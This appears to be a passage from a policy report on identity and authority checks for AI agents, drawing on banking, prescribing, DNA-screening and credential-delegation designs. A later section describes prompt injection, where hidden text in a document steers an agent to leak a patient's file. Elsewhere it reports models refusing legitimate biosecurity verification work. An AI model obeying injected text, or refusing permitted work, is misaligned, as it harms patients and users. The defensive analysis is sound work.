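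After that, an administrator chosen by the company generally adds colleagues to the business account and removes them when they leave. The provider may know the hospital very well but rely entirely on the administrator to identify who is using the account. That is enough for a security test of the hospital's own network, but not for a prescription.

### What banks must do, and what would carry over

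Banks have had to investigate their customers for decades. The main US statute is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. According to The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026), banks must verify customers' identities, assess each customer's risk of laundering money, and report suspicious transactions and cash transactions above $10,000. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets the international standards, and nearly every country has adopted laws based on them.

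After identifying customers and their beneficial owners, banks adjust their scrutiny to the risk. A pensioner with a savings account may get a simplified check, while a foreign minister gets an enhanced one, with questions about where the money came from. Banks also monitor accounts for transactions that do not fit the customer, such as sudden large transfers from abroad to a small bakery. When they suspect a crime, they report it to a government office called a financial intelligence unit. Many countries protect employees who report and forbid them to tip off the customer.

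An AI provider could copy banks' identity and ownership checks almost unchanged. It could also match its scrutiny to the risk, which is much the same idea as tiers. But a risky bank customer goes through the enhanced check to get an ordinary account, whereas an AI user would go through it to unlock something ordinary users can't have.

Monitoring and reporting depend more on the nature of money. A transfer has an amount, a sender and a recipient, and the banks at both ends record it. Launderers eventually want to spend the money, so investigators can follow it to them, and a bank can freeze it in the meantime. An AI provider cannot freeze advice that the user has already read, and often no institution at the other end has a matching record. The $10,000 threshold also has no obvious equivalent, because a single sentence can be a dangerous request.

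On the other hand, a provider can read the order its agent received and the steps the agent took, while a bank rarely knows why a customer is sending $9,000 to a stranger. An agent can also refuse before a crime takes place, whereas bank checks mostly deal with the proceeds of crimes that have already happened. An agent that relied on monitoring alone would give up this advantage.

The US Government Accountability Office found that law enforcement agencies had accessed less than 3% of the cash reports that banks filed from 2014 to 2023, according to Mayer Brown (2025). In a critique summarised by The Regulatory Review, Mirko Nazzari and Peter Reuter argue that banks have an incentive to over-report and none to combat money laundering. An AI law that penalised providers for missing a suspicious user but never for filing a useless report would give them the same incentive to over-report.

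### Asking for untraceable companies by email

The most direct test of whether firms check their customers' identities comes from researchers who posed as customers. In 2010 and 2011 they sent 7,146 emails to almost 3,800 firms that set up companies for clients, in more than 170 jurisdictions. They wrote as 21 fictitious consultants from different countries who wanted a company to limit liability, reduce tax and keep their affairs confidential. Each email asked what the company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed.

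International rules require such firms to be able to trace a company to its real owner. Findley and colleagues counted a reply as fully compliant if the firm required an authenticated copy of a photo ID, partly compliant if it accepted an ordinary copy, and non-compliant if it required no ID. They repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails.

| Outcome | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
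| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Firm wanted an authenticated ID | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Firm wanted an ordinary copy of an ID | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Firm wanted no ID | 8.7% | 10.0% |

Of the firms that replied, 22% asked for no ID in the first round and about a quarter asked for none in the second. Governments had tightened ownership rules between the rounds, but firms seem to have become no stricter and perhaps slightly laxer. Findley and colleagues are cautious about this trend because the two rounds used different lists of firms and the industry had changed.

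Firms in rich countries did worse than those in tax havens. In the first round, a customer would have had to email about 10 firms in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to get an offer of an untraceable company, compared with more than 25 in offshore financial centres. The United States had done more than most countries to spread the identification rule, but many American firms broke it. They ignored 78% of the emails, but in 274 of the 660 replies they were willing to set up a company without any ID, and in only 62 did they ask for ID.

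Findley and colleagues compared firms' behaviour in the first round with an index of each country's rules and found that firms tended to behave better where the rules were stricter. They call the relationship relatively strong, but its r² is 0.17, so differences in the rules account for only about a sixth of the variation in what firms did.

The experiment also found that firms mostly did not look harder at suspicious customers, even though adjusting to risk is meant to be the core of the system. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (American Journal of Political Science, 2014) reports some exceptions. When an email hinted at terrorism or mentioned the US tax authority, fewer firms offered an anonymous company, but fewer also complied with the ID rule, apparently because some avoided the customer instead of running the check. Compliance also fell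 when the customer offered to pay a premium, which may be relevant to AI providers that charge extra for their most powerful tier.

Some firms that offered by email to set up a company may have demanded a passport later, so the figures may understate how often firms check identity. But they probably overstate how well the checks work, because they count every request for ID as a success, although the consultants did not exist and a good forgery might have satisfied some of the firms. Even so, about a quarter of the firms that replied were willing to serve a client under a false name without any identity document.

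A determined customer also needs only one careless firm. If each email independently has a 10% chance of getting an offer, 10 emails give a 65% chance of at least one offer, and 20 give 88%. AI users can shop around in the same way. There are far fewer leading AI companies than firms that sell companies, so a regulator could watch the AI companies more closely. But people who run an open-weight model on their own machines don't need anyone to approve an account.

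### How much crime the rules prevent

Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimates that anti-money laundering rules worldwide affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and cost more than a hundred times what authorities recover. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the underlying figures, in which authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds a year, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. Pol warns that the data are poorly validated and that the findings cannot be definitive.

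Although nobody knows how much criminal money there is, Pol's $3 billion appears to be a tiny share of it. The Regulatory Review cites a UN estimate that criminals launder between $800 billion and $2 trillion a year, and $3 billion is between 0.15% and 0.4% of that.

A better objection is that the amount seized is a poor measure of success, because it leaves out any crimes that the rules deterred and any extra trouble that they caused criminals. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) point out this omission in *No Country for Dirty Money?*, where they put the published estimates of intercepted funds at 0.1% to 1.1%.

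Fracassi and colleagues used the FATF's inspection schedule to look for such effects. The FATF evaluates each country about once a decade, in an order it fixes well in advance, and countries make more than 85% of their improvements during the three-year assessment period. The researchers could therefore compare countries under assessment with countries that were not, with little concern that a crime wave had prompted the inspection.

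Detection of money laundering rose by 31% after an evaluation, but the researchers found no measurable change in drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption or fraud over the next four years. They do not conclude that the rules fail to reduce crime, because crime statistics are noisy, four years may be too short, and stricter rules might prevent some crimes while exposing others, leaving the recorded total unchanged. They also cite a 2020 study of Colombia by Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams, in which criminals deposited less money in banks after enforcement increased. Criminals do react to the rules, but it is still unknown whether they commit fewer crimes.

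The costs are easier to see. Mayer Brown cites an estimate that compliance costs $61 billion a year in the United States and Canada. Fracassi and colleagues found that a country's cross-border trade fell by about 4% after an evaluation, although foreign direct investment rose by about 8%, perhaps because investors trusted the country more. In *Anti-Money Laundering*, Judge and Kashyap (2024) call the regime complicated, expensive and apparently far from effective, but acknowledge that its effectiveness is hard to measure.

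For AI, Pol's figure is a weak argument against checking identities, because it measures how much money governments take from criminals, which depends on police and courts as well as banks, rather than how often an impostor gets an account. The risk that a regulator will mistake paperwork for results, which is easy to do, is a stronger warning. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and faced more than $3 billion in penalties. According to The Regulatory Review, its compliance programme was adequate on paper, yet it had left $18.3 trillion in transactions unmonitored over a decade.

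In April 2026 the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau proposed judging banks more by outcomes than by procedures. The proposal would also give banks more discretion and limit enforcement to serious or systemic failures. Its value depends on measuring those outcomes, and nobody has managed to do that for money laundering. AI regulators could do better by copying the shell-company experiment. An inspector could apply for a tier with false documents, or ask a verified account's agent for something the account holder has no right to order, and publish how often these attempts succeeded.

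### Extending the rules to computing power

The first serious proposals to bring know-your-customer rules to AI concerned companies that rent out computing power rather than those that offer models. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government set a threshold of computing power that would exempt most customers but cover developers of the most capable models, and adjust it over time. Above the threshold, providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. The government would also have to build the expertise to run the scheme and persuade other countries to adopt similar ones, since otherwise customers could rent computing power abroad.

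In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers (Department of Commerce, 2024). The companies and their foreign resellers would also have had to report foreigners they knew to be training large AI models that could assist cyberattacks, and the department could have restricted access for certain people or countries (National Law Review).

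The Commerce Department's proposed know-your-customer rule for AI cloud services drew on two executive orders. President Trump revoked one of them, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, in January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which relies on a copy from March 2025.

The department's November 2026 rule on remote access to chips relies instead on its power over exports. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule took effect on 19 November without prior public comment. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the department is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and data centres that already serve the restricted customers have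 90 days to get a licence.

The restriction depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so the seller does not need to determine every user's nationality, which Anthropic could not do in June. It applies only when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides the restricted companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the export rules' measure of chip power. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

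The rule applies to exporters who know how the chips will be used. On its own, this condition could reward sellers for not asking, which is a good reason to also require them to investigate customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, will be harder to police. The location of a company's headquarters does not show whether it is using rented chips to recommend products or to train a powerful model, so the seller needs evidence of what the customer is doing as well as who it is.

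A threshold of this kind suits the training of large models, which requires a great deal of computing power, but it would miss most of the conduct an agent might have to refuse. An agent can send a false prescription or break into a small company's network using so little computing power that no cloud provider would notice.

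## Licence checks built into software for drugs and DNA

An AI agent can easily write a false prescription, but it is harder to get an American pharmacy to accept one. If the drug is a controlled substance such as oxycodone, the software that sends the prescription must first require a registered prescriber to sign it. Suppliers of synthetic DNA run a comparable check on laboratories that order genetic sequences found in dangerous pathogens. Like the proposal for AI agents, both systems block a restricted act until the person requesting it shows that they are entitled to it.

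### From registration to signature

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 requires the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to strictly control how drugs are dispensed and to deter people from diverting them to illegal uses. According to CHCF (2017), a California health foundation, the agency's rules long assumed that prescriptions were on paper. DEA's *Electronic prescriptions for controlled substances* (2010) allowed electronic prescriptions with separate safeguards, which are now in Part 1311 of Title 21 of the federal regulations.

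A doctor in a small practice who wants to prescribe oxycodone electronically first needs a state licence and a DEA registration that covers this class of drug. She then has to prove her identity to a credential provider or certification authority that meets federal approval requirements, so the company that sells her the software cannot simply vouch for her. The regulation is older than NIST's present assurance levels, but LogiCoy's *EPCS Electronic Prescribing of Controlled Substances*, a software vendor's guide, equates the requirement with the middle level or higher.

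The doctor receives a credential with two of three factors: a password or other secret, a biometric such as a fingerprint, and a physical token separate from the computer she is using.

A prescriber can't sign prescriptions in the software until two people have authorised her, so a dishonest clerk would need an accomplice to give an impostor access. Enterprise Health's *Prescriber Responsibilities & Transmission Requirements* says that a practice must designate at least two people to manage access. One confirms that the prescriber's registration and state licence are current and enters her permission to sign. The other, who must be a registered prescriber, approves the entry with a two-factor credential. In a hospital, under eCFR's *Requirements for establishing logical access control*, the office that checks identities draws up a list of permitted prescribers, two individuals approve it,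 and a separate office receives it.

An assistant may fill in the prescription. The software then shows the doctor the patient, the drug and the dose, and she signs by using both factors again, even if she is already logged in. The software seals the record digitally so that later changes are detectable. It also logs security events and changes to access, and the regulation requires a daily check of the log for signs of tampering. Outside auditors or certifiers must test the software before anyone uses it for controlled drugs.

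If the doctor loses her token, she must tell the people who manage access within one business day, and they must cut off her access immediately. They must also end it when her registration expires or the DEA revokes it. The software authenticates the doctor every time she signs, but it depends on the practice to record that she has lost her authority, and the practice may find out late.

The regulation and the general rules on prescribing divide responsibility among several parties:

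| Task | Who is responsible | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the credential from others | Prescriber | The DEA may suspend or revoke the registration |
| Reporting a lost or compromised credential | Prescriber | The prescriber may have to answer for prescriptions that someone else signs with it |
| Making sure the prescription is lawful | Prescriber, even if an assistant typed it | The same penalties as for a paper prescription |
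| Keeping the software compliant | Software provider | Prescribers must stop using it for controlled drugs |
| Filling the prescription | Pharmacist | Penalties for knowingly filling an invalid one |

The reporting duty deals sensibly with stolen accounts. The doctor is the person most likely to notice a theft, and has a reason to report it promptly because a doctor who hides it is in a much worse position.

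The rule is detailed, but evidence of its results is thin. Congress passed a law in 2018 that requires electronic prescribing for most controlled drugs under Medicare's drug benefit, so wide adoption would mainly show that prescribers obey the law. A fall in forged or diverted prescriptions would also be hard to attribute to the rule, because states were introducing prescription databases and limits on opioid supplies in the same period. The software can't stop a registered doctor from selling prescriptions to addicts, because that doctor passes every check, and only the pharmacist or an investigator might notice the pattern.

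### Two questions about a DNA order

Laboratories order synthetic DNA by sending a supplier the sequence they want. The supplier checks whether the sequence is dangerous and whether the customer should have it. Software can do most of the first check by comparing the order with a database of "sequences of concern", which come from or contribute to dangerous pathogens and toxins, but the second usually needs a person.

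*Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares four sets of guidance from 2024: a US government framework, British government guidance, an industry protocol and an international standard. All four call for suppliers to verify every customer's identity, but to investigate a customer's legitimacy and intended use only when an order contains a sequence of concern. A university biologist can therefore face a light check when buying a gene for a fluorescent protein and a much heavier one when buying a gene from a virus.

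Checking the customer behind a flagged order costs an estimated £73, compared with £0.53 for checking the sequence, according to figures cited in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026). Staff may have to read the customer's publications, confirm that they work at a university, and find whoever oversees biological safety there. Carter and colleagues report that customers asked to describe their intended use often write only "research purposes".

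Screening DNA orders is difficult because nobody has settled who counts as a legitimate customer. In *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis*, Rose, Alexanian and colleagues (2024) ask whether a scientist needs related publications before ordering a sequence of concern, and whether a company registration is enough to verify a diagnostics start-up. The previous US guidance left suppliers to write their own criteria for filling an order, which *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* (2026) links to inconsistent decisions. A pharmacy doesn't have to decide which doctors may prescribe oxycodone, because the DEA has already done so.

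Requiring a single document can shut out legitimate laboratories. IBBIS, a Geneva non-profit that develops screening tools, drafted an order form that required established life-science institutions to provide a biosafety sign-off. It then learned that some highly reputable laboratories have no formal approval process. The revised guidance accepts other evidence, such as official certification or proof that the institution provides biosafety training, and recommends checking at least two indicators. This keeps such laboratories from losing access, but each supplier has more evidence to interpret.

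### Exemption certificates

SecureDNA, a free screening system, tries to move this judgement to someone better placed to make it. In *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2026) describe how SecureDNA uses cryptography to compare orders with a database of hazards without exposing customers' designs or the database.

Without an exemption, a laboratory with good reason to work on a listed pathogen would trigger an alert every time it ordered the pathogen's DNA. SecureDNA therefore lets a biosafety officer, the person who oversees biological risk at an institution, approve a researcher for particular sequences through a digitally signed exemption certificate. The researcher submits the certificate with an order, along with a code from a device that shows the person using the certificate is authorized to do so. The system still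 screens the whole order but allows matches that the certificate covers. If a researcher approved for one virus orders a sequence from another, the system refuses the order as usual.

The certificate records an officer's decision, so its value depends on that officer. An officer can ask about the project and inspect the laboratory, which a supplier on another continent can't easily do. But the officer works for the institution that wants the DNA. Carter and colleagues call the system a pilot and point out that even detailed approvals seldom list every person on a project or every sequence it will need. Honest researchers therefore have to request new certificates more often when each one covers less.

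A stricter form of clearance already exists for possessing the pathogens themselves. *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2023) describes how the US select agent programme, which regulates the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, clears a named person. The institution's responsible official requests the clearance, but the government does the check, and the process involves a unique number from the Justice Department, a form, two fingerprint cards and a review by the FBI. Some respondents to a US consultation, summarised in *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* (2024), wanted the government to pre-screen DNA customers too, which would give suppliers something closer to the DEA's register.

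### Rules that follow the money

DNA screening began as a voluntary practice. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to private efforts in the mid-2000s. The US government issued its first guidance, also voluntary, in 2010. In July 2026, Acelas and colleagues wrote that no jurisdiction explicitly required suppliers to screen customers. Britain had guidance, and the EU's Biotech Act, which might impose such a duty, was still a draft.

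On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy, which will take full effect in October 2027. It requires anyone who receives federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA only from approved suppliers. According to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, by the research-training organisation CITI Program, these suppliers must verify their customers, send orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA) through a screening service that NIST has verified, and keep records for at least eight years. The health department will publish the list of approved suppliers.

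The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, these machines must refuse any job not authorised by a verified screening service, except for limited offline use under NIST-verified conditions. This is a close physical counterpart to an AI agent that refuses by default, with the check on equipment the user owns.

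Penalties fall mainly on the buyers. A researcher who breaks the rule can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to supervise their staff. But the policy can't penalise privately funded laboratories this way, and *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (2026) estimates that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. NTI wants Congress to extend the duty to every supplier.

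Mehta and Hopkins (2026) suggest in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American market rules could spread screening abroad, because suppliers may find it simpler to screen everyone than to maintain two systems. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide now have screening that outsiders can identify. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, a report by the think tank IFP, estimates that roughly 80% of commercial suppliers would have to screen before the risk fell meaningfully.

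### How well the customer checks work

Acelas and colleagues tested whether AI models could do the research part of customer screening. They built 41 profiles from real scientists, paired each with a simulated order for a sequence of concern, and asked five models and two human experts to check the customer's employer, email domain, sanctions status and relevant work. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with access to specialised databases, was right 90.2% of the time, against 89.0% for the experts. Screening with it cost $1.18 per customer, including a human's final decision, compared with $14.04 for a human doing everything.

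The saving matters because cost is a major reason suppliers skip customer checks. The accuracy figures are less reassuring, because the sample was small and the grader knew which answers came from models. More importantly, every profile described a real scientist. The test therefore measured how well screeners find public information rather than how well they catch impostors, who could copy the details of a scientist with an excellent publication record.

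The researchers also had to exclude several models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, because these models often refused the task on biosecurity grounds, even though its purpose was to prevent misuse. Identity verification is supposed to fix this kind of mistaken refusal, which here affected people working on verification itself.

Adversarial tests are a better guide to security. In *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) obtained unregulated DNA from dozens of suppliers that would have been enough for a skilled person to recreate the 1918 influenza virus. The gap was mostly in what the law lists, so better passport checks would not have closed it. For customer checks, the nearest thing to the shell-company experiment is a project that the Engineering Biology Research Consortium describes in *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST)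 of DNA Synthesis Screening*. The consortium plans to approach suppliers with different kinds of customer and sequence and see how they respond. The new US policy gives NIST a similar testing role, though only as far as its funding allows.

### From a short list to open-ended requests

Both regimes tie a credential to a particular person, unlock a narrow set of acts and record each use. Both work best where a public body has already decided who qualifies and keeps a register, as the DEA does for prescribers. DNA suppliers usually lack such a register, which causes most of the cost and inconsistency in their checks.

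Both also start from a list. The prescribing software identifies oxycodone as a controlled drug from the name entered on the form. A DNA order is a string of letters that a program can compare with other strings. Even for DNA, the boundaries are unclear. Carter and colleagues point to export controls on sequences that "endow or enhance pathogenicity", but that phrase does not specify which sequences qualify.

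A general AI agent gets requests such as "move my mother's savings into my account before Friday". The user may hold a power of attorney and be paying for her care, or may be stealing from her. The agent has to recognise that the transfer needs someone else's permission before it can ask for the right proof, and the request doesn't mention permission. The agent may also receive the task in pieces that each look like ordinary paperwork.

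Mistakes at this stage are harmful because an unrecognised request never reaches the check. The stricter check in the earlier example was worth having because it stopped 95 of the 100 unlawful requests. Suppose the agent fails to recognise five of the 100 as restricted. Those five are granted without a check, and on average 4.75 of the other 95 pass it. The harm is then 9,750 units against a benefit of 9,405, so the arrangement does more harm than good, even though the check is as accurate as before.

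One partial solution is to leave the licence check in the prescribing software. An agent can draft a prescription for a doctor, much as an assistant does now, but the software will not send it until the doctor signs with her own credential. She must not give that credential to anyone else, and nothing in the rule suggests that she could give it to a program. The agent then doesn't need to judge whether its principal is a doctor. The check also works if someone has used a prompt to get the agent to break its own rules, provided that the agent has no other way to reach the pharmacy. The weakness is that the doctor may start signing drafts without reading them once the first few hundred have been correct.

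Many restricted acts don't require specialised tools. An agent can write a threatening letter with a word processor and break into a network with ordinary software. For network access, the exemption certificate is a better model than the DEA's register, because no public body keeps a list of who has agreed to a security test. The network's owner could issue a signed certificate that names the tester, the machines and the dates, and the agent could refuse to act outside those terms. The agent would still need to confirm that the certificate came from the real owner.

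## Identifiers for AI agents and proof of who sent them

Suppose a doctor has passed her AI provider's checks and asks her agent to collect a patient's blood results from a hospital laboratory. The provider knows who she is, but the laboratory receives only a program's request for confidential records. It may release them to the doctor but not to a stranger, so it must establish whose agent this is, whether that person is entitled to the results, and whether she asked for them. If the agent passes part of the job to a second agent, the laboratory must establish the same things about a program the doctor may never have heard of.

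The doctor could take a shortcut and give the agent her password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, reports that this has quickly become common. The server then can't tell the agent from the doctor, so it gives the agent access to everything she can see and records the agent's actions as hers. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a 2025 white paper from the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, calls this impersonation. It recommends delegation instead, in which the credential names both the doctor who granted the authority and the agent that uses it.

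### What an agent identifier contains

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes an ID as having two parts. The first is an identifier, a unique string that names the system and then the particular copy of it, so the doctor's agent might be "clinic-assistant:7f3a". The second is a set of attributes, which can include the company that runs the agent, its safety documentation, past incidents, and any agent that created it. The paper proposes including the user's identity only where the stakes are high.

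The identifier belongs to an instance, which is roughly one user's continuous session with a system. Thousands of people may be using the same model at once, and an attacker may have hijacked one of their sessions. Labels for models and accounts are too coarse to pick it out:

| What the label identifies | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version and safety documentation | Which user sent the agent |
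| Account | API key | Which of the account's agents made the request, and what that agent did at other services |
| Instance | Agent ID | Whether the principal had authority for the request |

In this scheme, the company that runs the agent issues the ID because it can see most new sessions start. Other designs have other issuers. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey, reports that standards bodies mostly treat agents as "workloads", running programs that receive certificates much as other company software does. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes that users register their own agents on a public blockchain. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, would tie a short-lived identity to a signature of the agent's current code and model, so an altered agent would no longer match its credential.

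Anyone can copy an ID that is just a plain label. Chan and colleagues consider three other attacks. An attacker could change an ID on its way to the recipient, which encrypted connections guard against, or invent one and attribute it to a respected issuer, which digital signatures guard against. An attacker could also attach a genuine ID to a different agent, and guarding against this requires a cryptographic link between the ID and what the agent sends.

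The recipient still has to trust the issuer. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) give the example of TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. According to a 2009 study they cite, sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

The 2025 paper also distinguishes an agent's ID from identity binding, which means verifying a person or company and linking that person or company to the agent. A car's number plate is similar in that other drivers can report the number without learning the owner's name. A trusted intermediary could hold the name of an agent's principal and reveal it when, for example, a victim needs to sue.

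Links between IDs would help investigators when an agent creates other agents. In an example from the 2024 paper, a user has an agent create several sub-agents to make scam phone calls. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID with the call, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might be able to do this anyway by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time. A user can also break the link by copying one session's instructions into a new session.

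### A credential for one errand

The laboratory could use an ID to find out which agent is calling and who is responsible for it, but not whether the doctor sent it for these results. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate credential to show that. The proposal builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another, or let an app read a calendar without getting the owner's password.

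The design uses three tokens, which are small signed files. An identity service authenticates the doctor and issues her user token. The agent's token describes the agent, which she has registered with the same service. She then signs a delegation token, which authorizes this agent to act for her and contains digital fingerprints of the other two tokens, so nobody can substitute another user or agent unnoticed. The AI provider could run the identity service itself and register new agents in the background.

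For the blood results, the delegation might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Principal | Fingerprint of the doctor's identity token |
| Agent | clinic-assistant:7f3a, with the fingerprint of its token and its public key |
| Supporting attestation | Medical licence, signed by the licensing board |
| Permitted act | Read |
| Target | Blood results of patient 4471 |
| Recipient | The hospital laboratory's server |
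| Valid | 9 December 2026, 09:00 to 12:00 |
| Further delegation | One step, for reading only |
| Revocation | Address where the recipient can check whether the doctor has withdrawn the delegation |
| Signature | The doctor's |

The licence needs its own signature because a delegation can only pass on authority the signer already has. An accountant could sign a technically valid delegation for the same records. South and colleagues allow for additions like a signed licence through verifiable credentials, a standard format for signed statements about a person or an agent. The format also lets the holder reveal some facts and withhold others.

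At 09:40 the agent presents the credential. The server checks the signatures with the signers' public keys and confirms that the fingerprints match the tokens. The agent then has to sign the request with its own private key. NIST recommends this kind of check because many access tokens can be used by anyone who gets hold of them.

Next, the server compares the request with the act, target and time that the delegation permits. Ordinary software can do this, so the agent's persuasive wording makes no difference. Finally, the server checks that the doctor has not withdrawn the delegation and that her licence is still current. The credential doesn't show whether she is treating this patient, but the laboratory can look up who ordered the tests.

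These checks might also change who bears the loss when an agent acts without authority. Under the legal doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be responsible for an act that an outsider reasonably believed the agent had authority to perform, even if the principal never gave that authority. South and colleagues argue that recipients would need this doctrine less if they could verify the delegation directly. A court might then be less sympathetic to a laboratory that could have verified the delegation but didn't.

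### Passing on less than one has

Suppose the doctor's agent wants a second agent, one that specialises in drug doses, to look at the patient's kidney function. It can issue a narrower grant, which allows the second agent to read only the creatinine result, only until 10:05, and not to delegate further. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a rule for such grants. Write A for the set of permitted acts, R for the set of recipients, T for the expiry time and L for the minimum level of security assurance. Then a grant from a parent agent to a child is valid only if:

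A(child) ⊆ A(parent), R(child) ⊆ R(parent), T(child) ≤ T(parent), L(child) ≥ L(parent)

Each agent can pass on only the authority it has, so no chain of agents can end up with more authority than the doctor gave the first one. The recipient has to check every link, including each agent's key. The rule doesn't stop a doctor from delegating more than the law allows her to, which is another reason for the separate licence.

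Standard tokens don't enforce this rule by themselves. According to *Bounded Agents* (2026), OAuth can record a chain of agents acting for one another, but it doesn't narrow their permissions at each step. It also doesn't restrict combinations of permitted acts. Permission to read blood results and permission to send emails may each be harmless alone, but an agent with both can leak the results.

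The software also needs a record of which permissions are narrower than others. For example, someone must enter the fact that creatinine is one of the blood results. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) sets out several types of delegation, including one that can be passed down only a fixed number of steps, but leaves each field to define a general ordering of permissions.

A doctor would probably rather type "get what I need for the noon appointment" than fill in a form. South and colleagues suggest that a model could translate such instructions into a list of permitted records, which the doctor would correct and approve. They would have the final list limit access to specific resources, such as particular files, because a computer can enforce "read this file" much more reliably than "prepare for the appointment". The model may translate the instruction wrongly, and a busy doctor may not notice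 one extra record in a long list.

### When a valid credential serves the wrong person

The agent may have a valid credential and still follow an attacker's instructions. Someone could hide text in a document attached to the blood results, telling the agent to forward the patient's file to an outside address. This attack, called prompt injection, makes the agent use the doctor's authority for someone else. Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy.

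Checking the doctor's identity more carefully would not help, because the agent is genuine and she did sign the delegation. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a proposal that attributes the problem to how models process text. A model receives its user's instructions and the descriptions of its tools as the same kind of input, although they should not carry the same authority.

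A narrow delegation limits the damage an attacker can do. If the doctor has 2,000 patients and has given the agent her password, the attacker may be able to reach all their records. The credential in the example gives access to only one patient's blood results and works only on the laboratory's server. The agent could still leak those results through an email account it can separately access, so combinations of permissions matter.

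Designers can also require new authorization for each sensitive action. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends this and warns against treating one agent's output as proof that the next agent has permission. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system called SUDP that ties a user's approval to a standard description of one operation. Under such a system, the doctor's approval to read a result could not authorize sending it anywhere.

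Asking the doctor to approve each step would catch some attacks, but she would soon stop reading the requests. Attackers already exploit this habit by sending people so many login prompts that they eventually accept one. NIST also warns that an agent can use a request for human input to ask for a password, and could then impersonate the user. Approval requests are therefore best kept for the few acts that could do serious harm.

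### Credentials that outlive the permission

If the doctor loses her licence at 10:00, her agent still holds a credential that does not expire until noon. A recipient that checks only the expiry time will miss the change, but one that checks for revocation at every request will catch it if someone has reported it.

Short credential lifetimes limit how long an agent can keep using a credential after the permission behind it ends. If a permission ends at a random moment during the life of an eight-hour credential, the credential remains usable for another four hours on average. For a five-minute credential the average is two and a half minutes, but an agent that works for eight hours then needs 96 of them, and each renewal has to include a new check of the doctor's status. The prototype in *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (2026) gives each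 key two time limits and sets the shorter one by the agent's trust level, at two hours for high trust, one hour for medium and five minutes for low.

*Agent Authenticator* also lists events that end a credential early, such as an administrator's order, the end of the user's login session, or a failed check of the agent's software. When the identity service revokes a login, the system automatically destroys the keys that depend on it.

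Cancelling the credential may not stop the work. If an operator shuts down an agent, its sub-agents may carry on unnoticed, so *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls for the stop signal to pass down to them. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that revocation should also halt automated tasks already waiting to run and, where the law requires it, trigger data deletion. Deletion requires whoever has the data to cooperate.

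Revoking access requires more care when an agent serves several people. If two doctors use the same dosing agent and one is suspended, cutting off the agent entirely would interrupt the other doctor's work. VERA, another system in the *Rethinking Access Control* survey, treats each delegation as a separate link and removes only the suspended doctor's. The agent keeps its access as long as one independent chain of permission remains valid.

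### Shared accounts, resellers and models without identifiers

If a dozen employees at a clinic share one API key, a laboratory can trace a request to the clinic, but not to the doctor or receptionist who made it. People also tend to leave such keys in configuration files and logs, where others can find them. NIST proposes giving each agent its own identifier and credentials and tying them to the person or system that operates it. For an act that requires a personal licence, the laboratory should accept only a delegation that the licence holder has signed.

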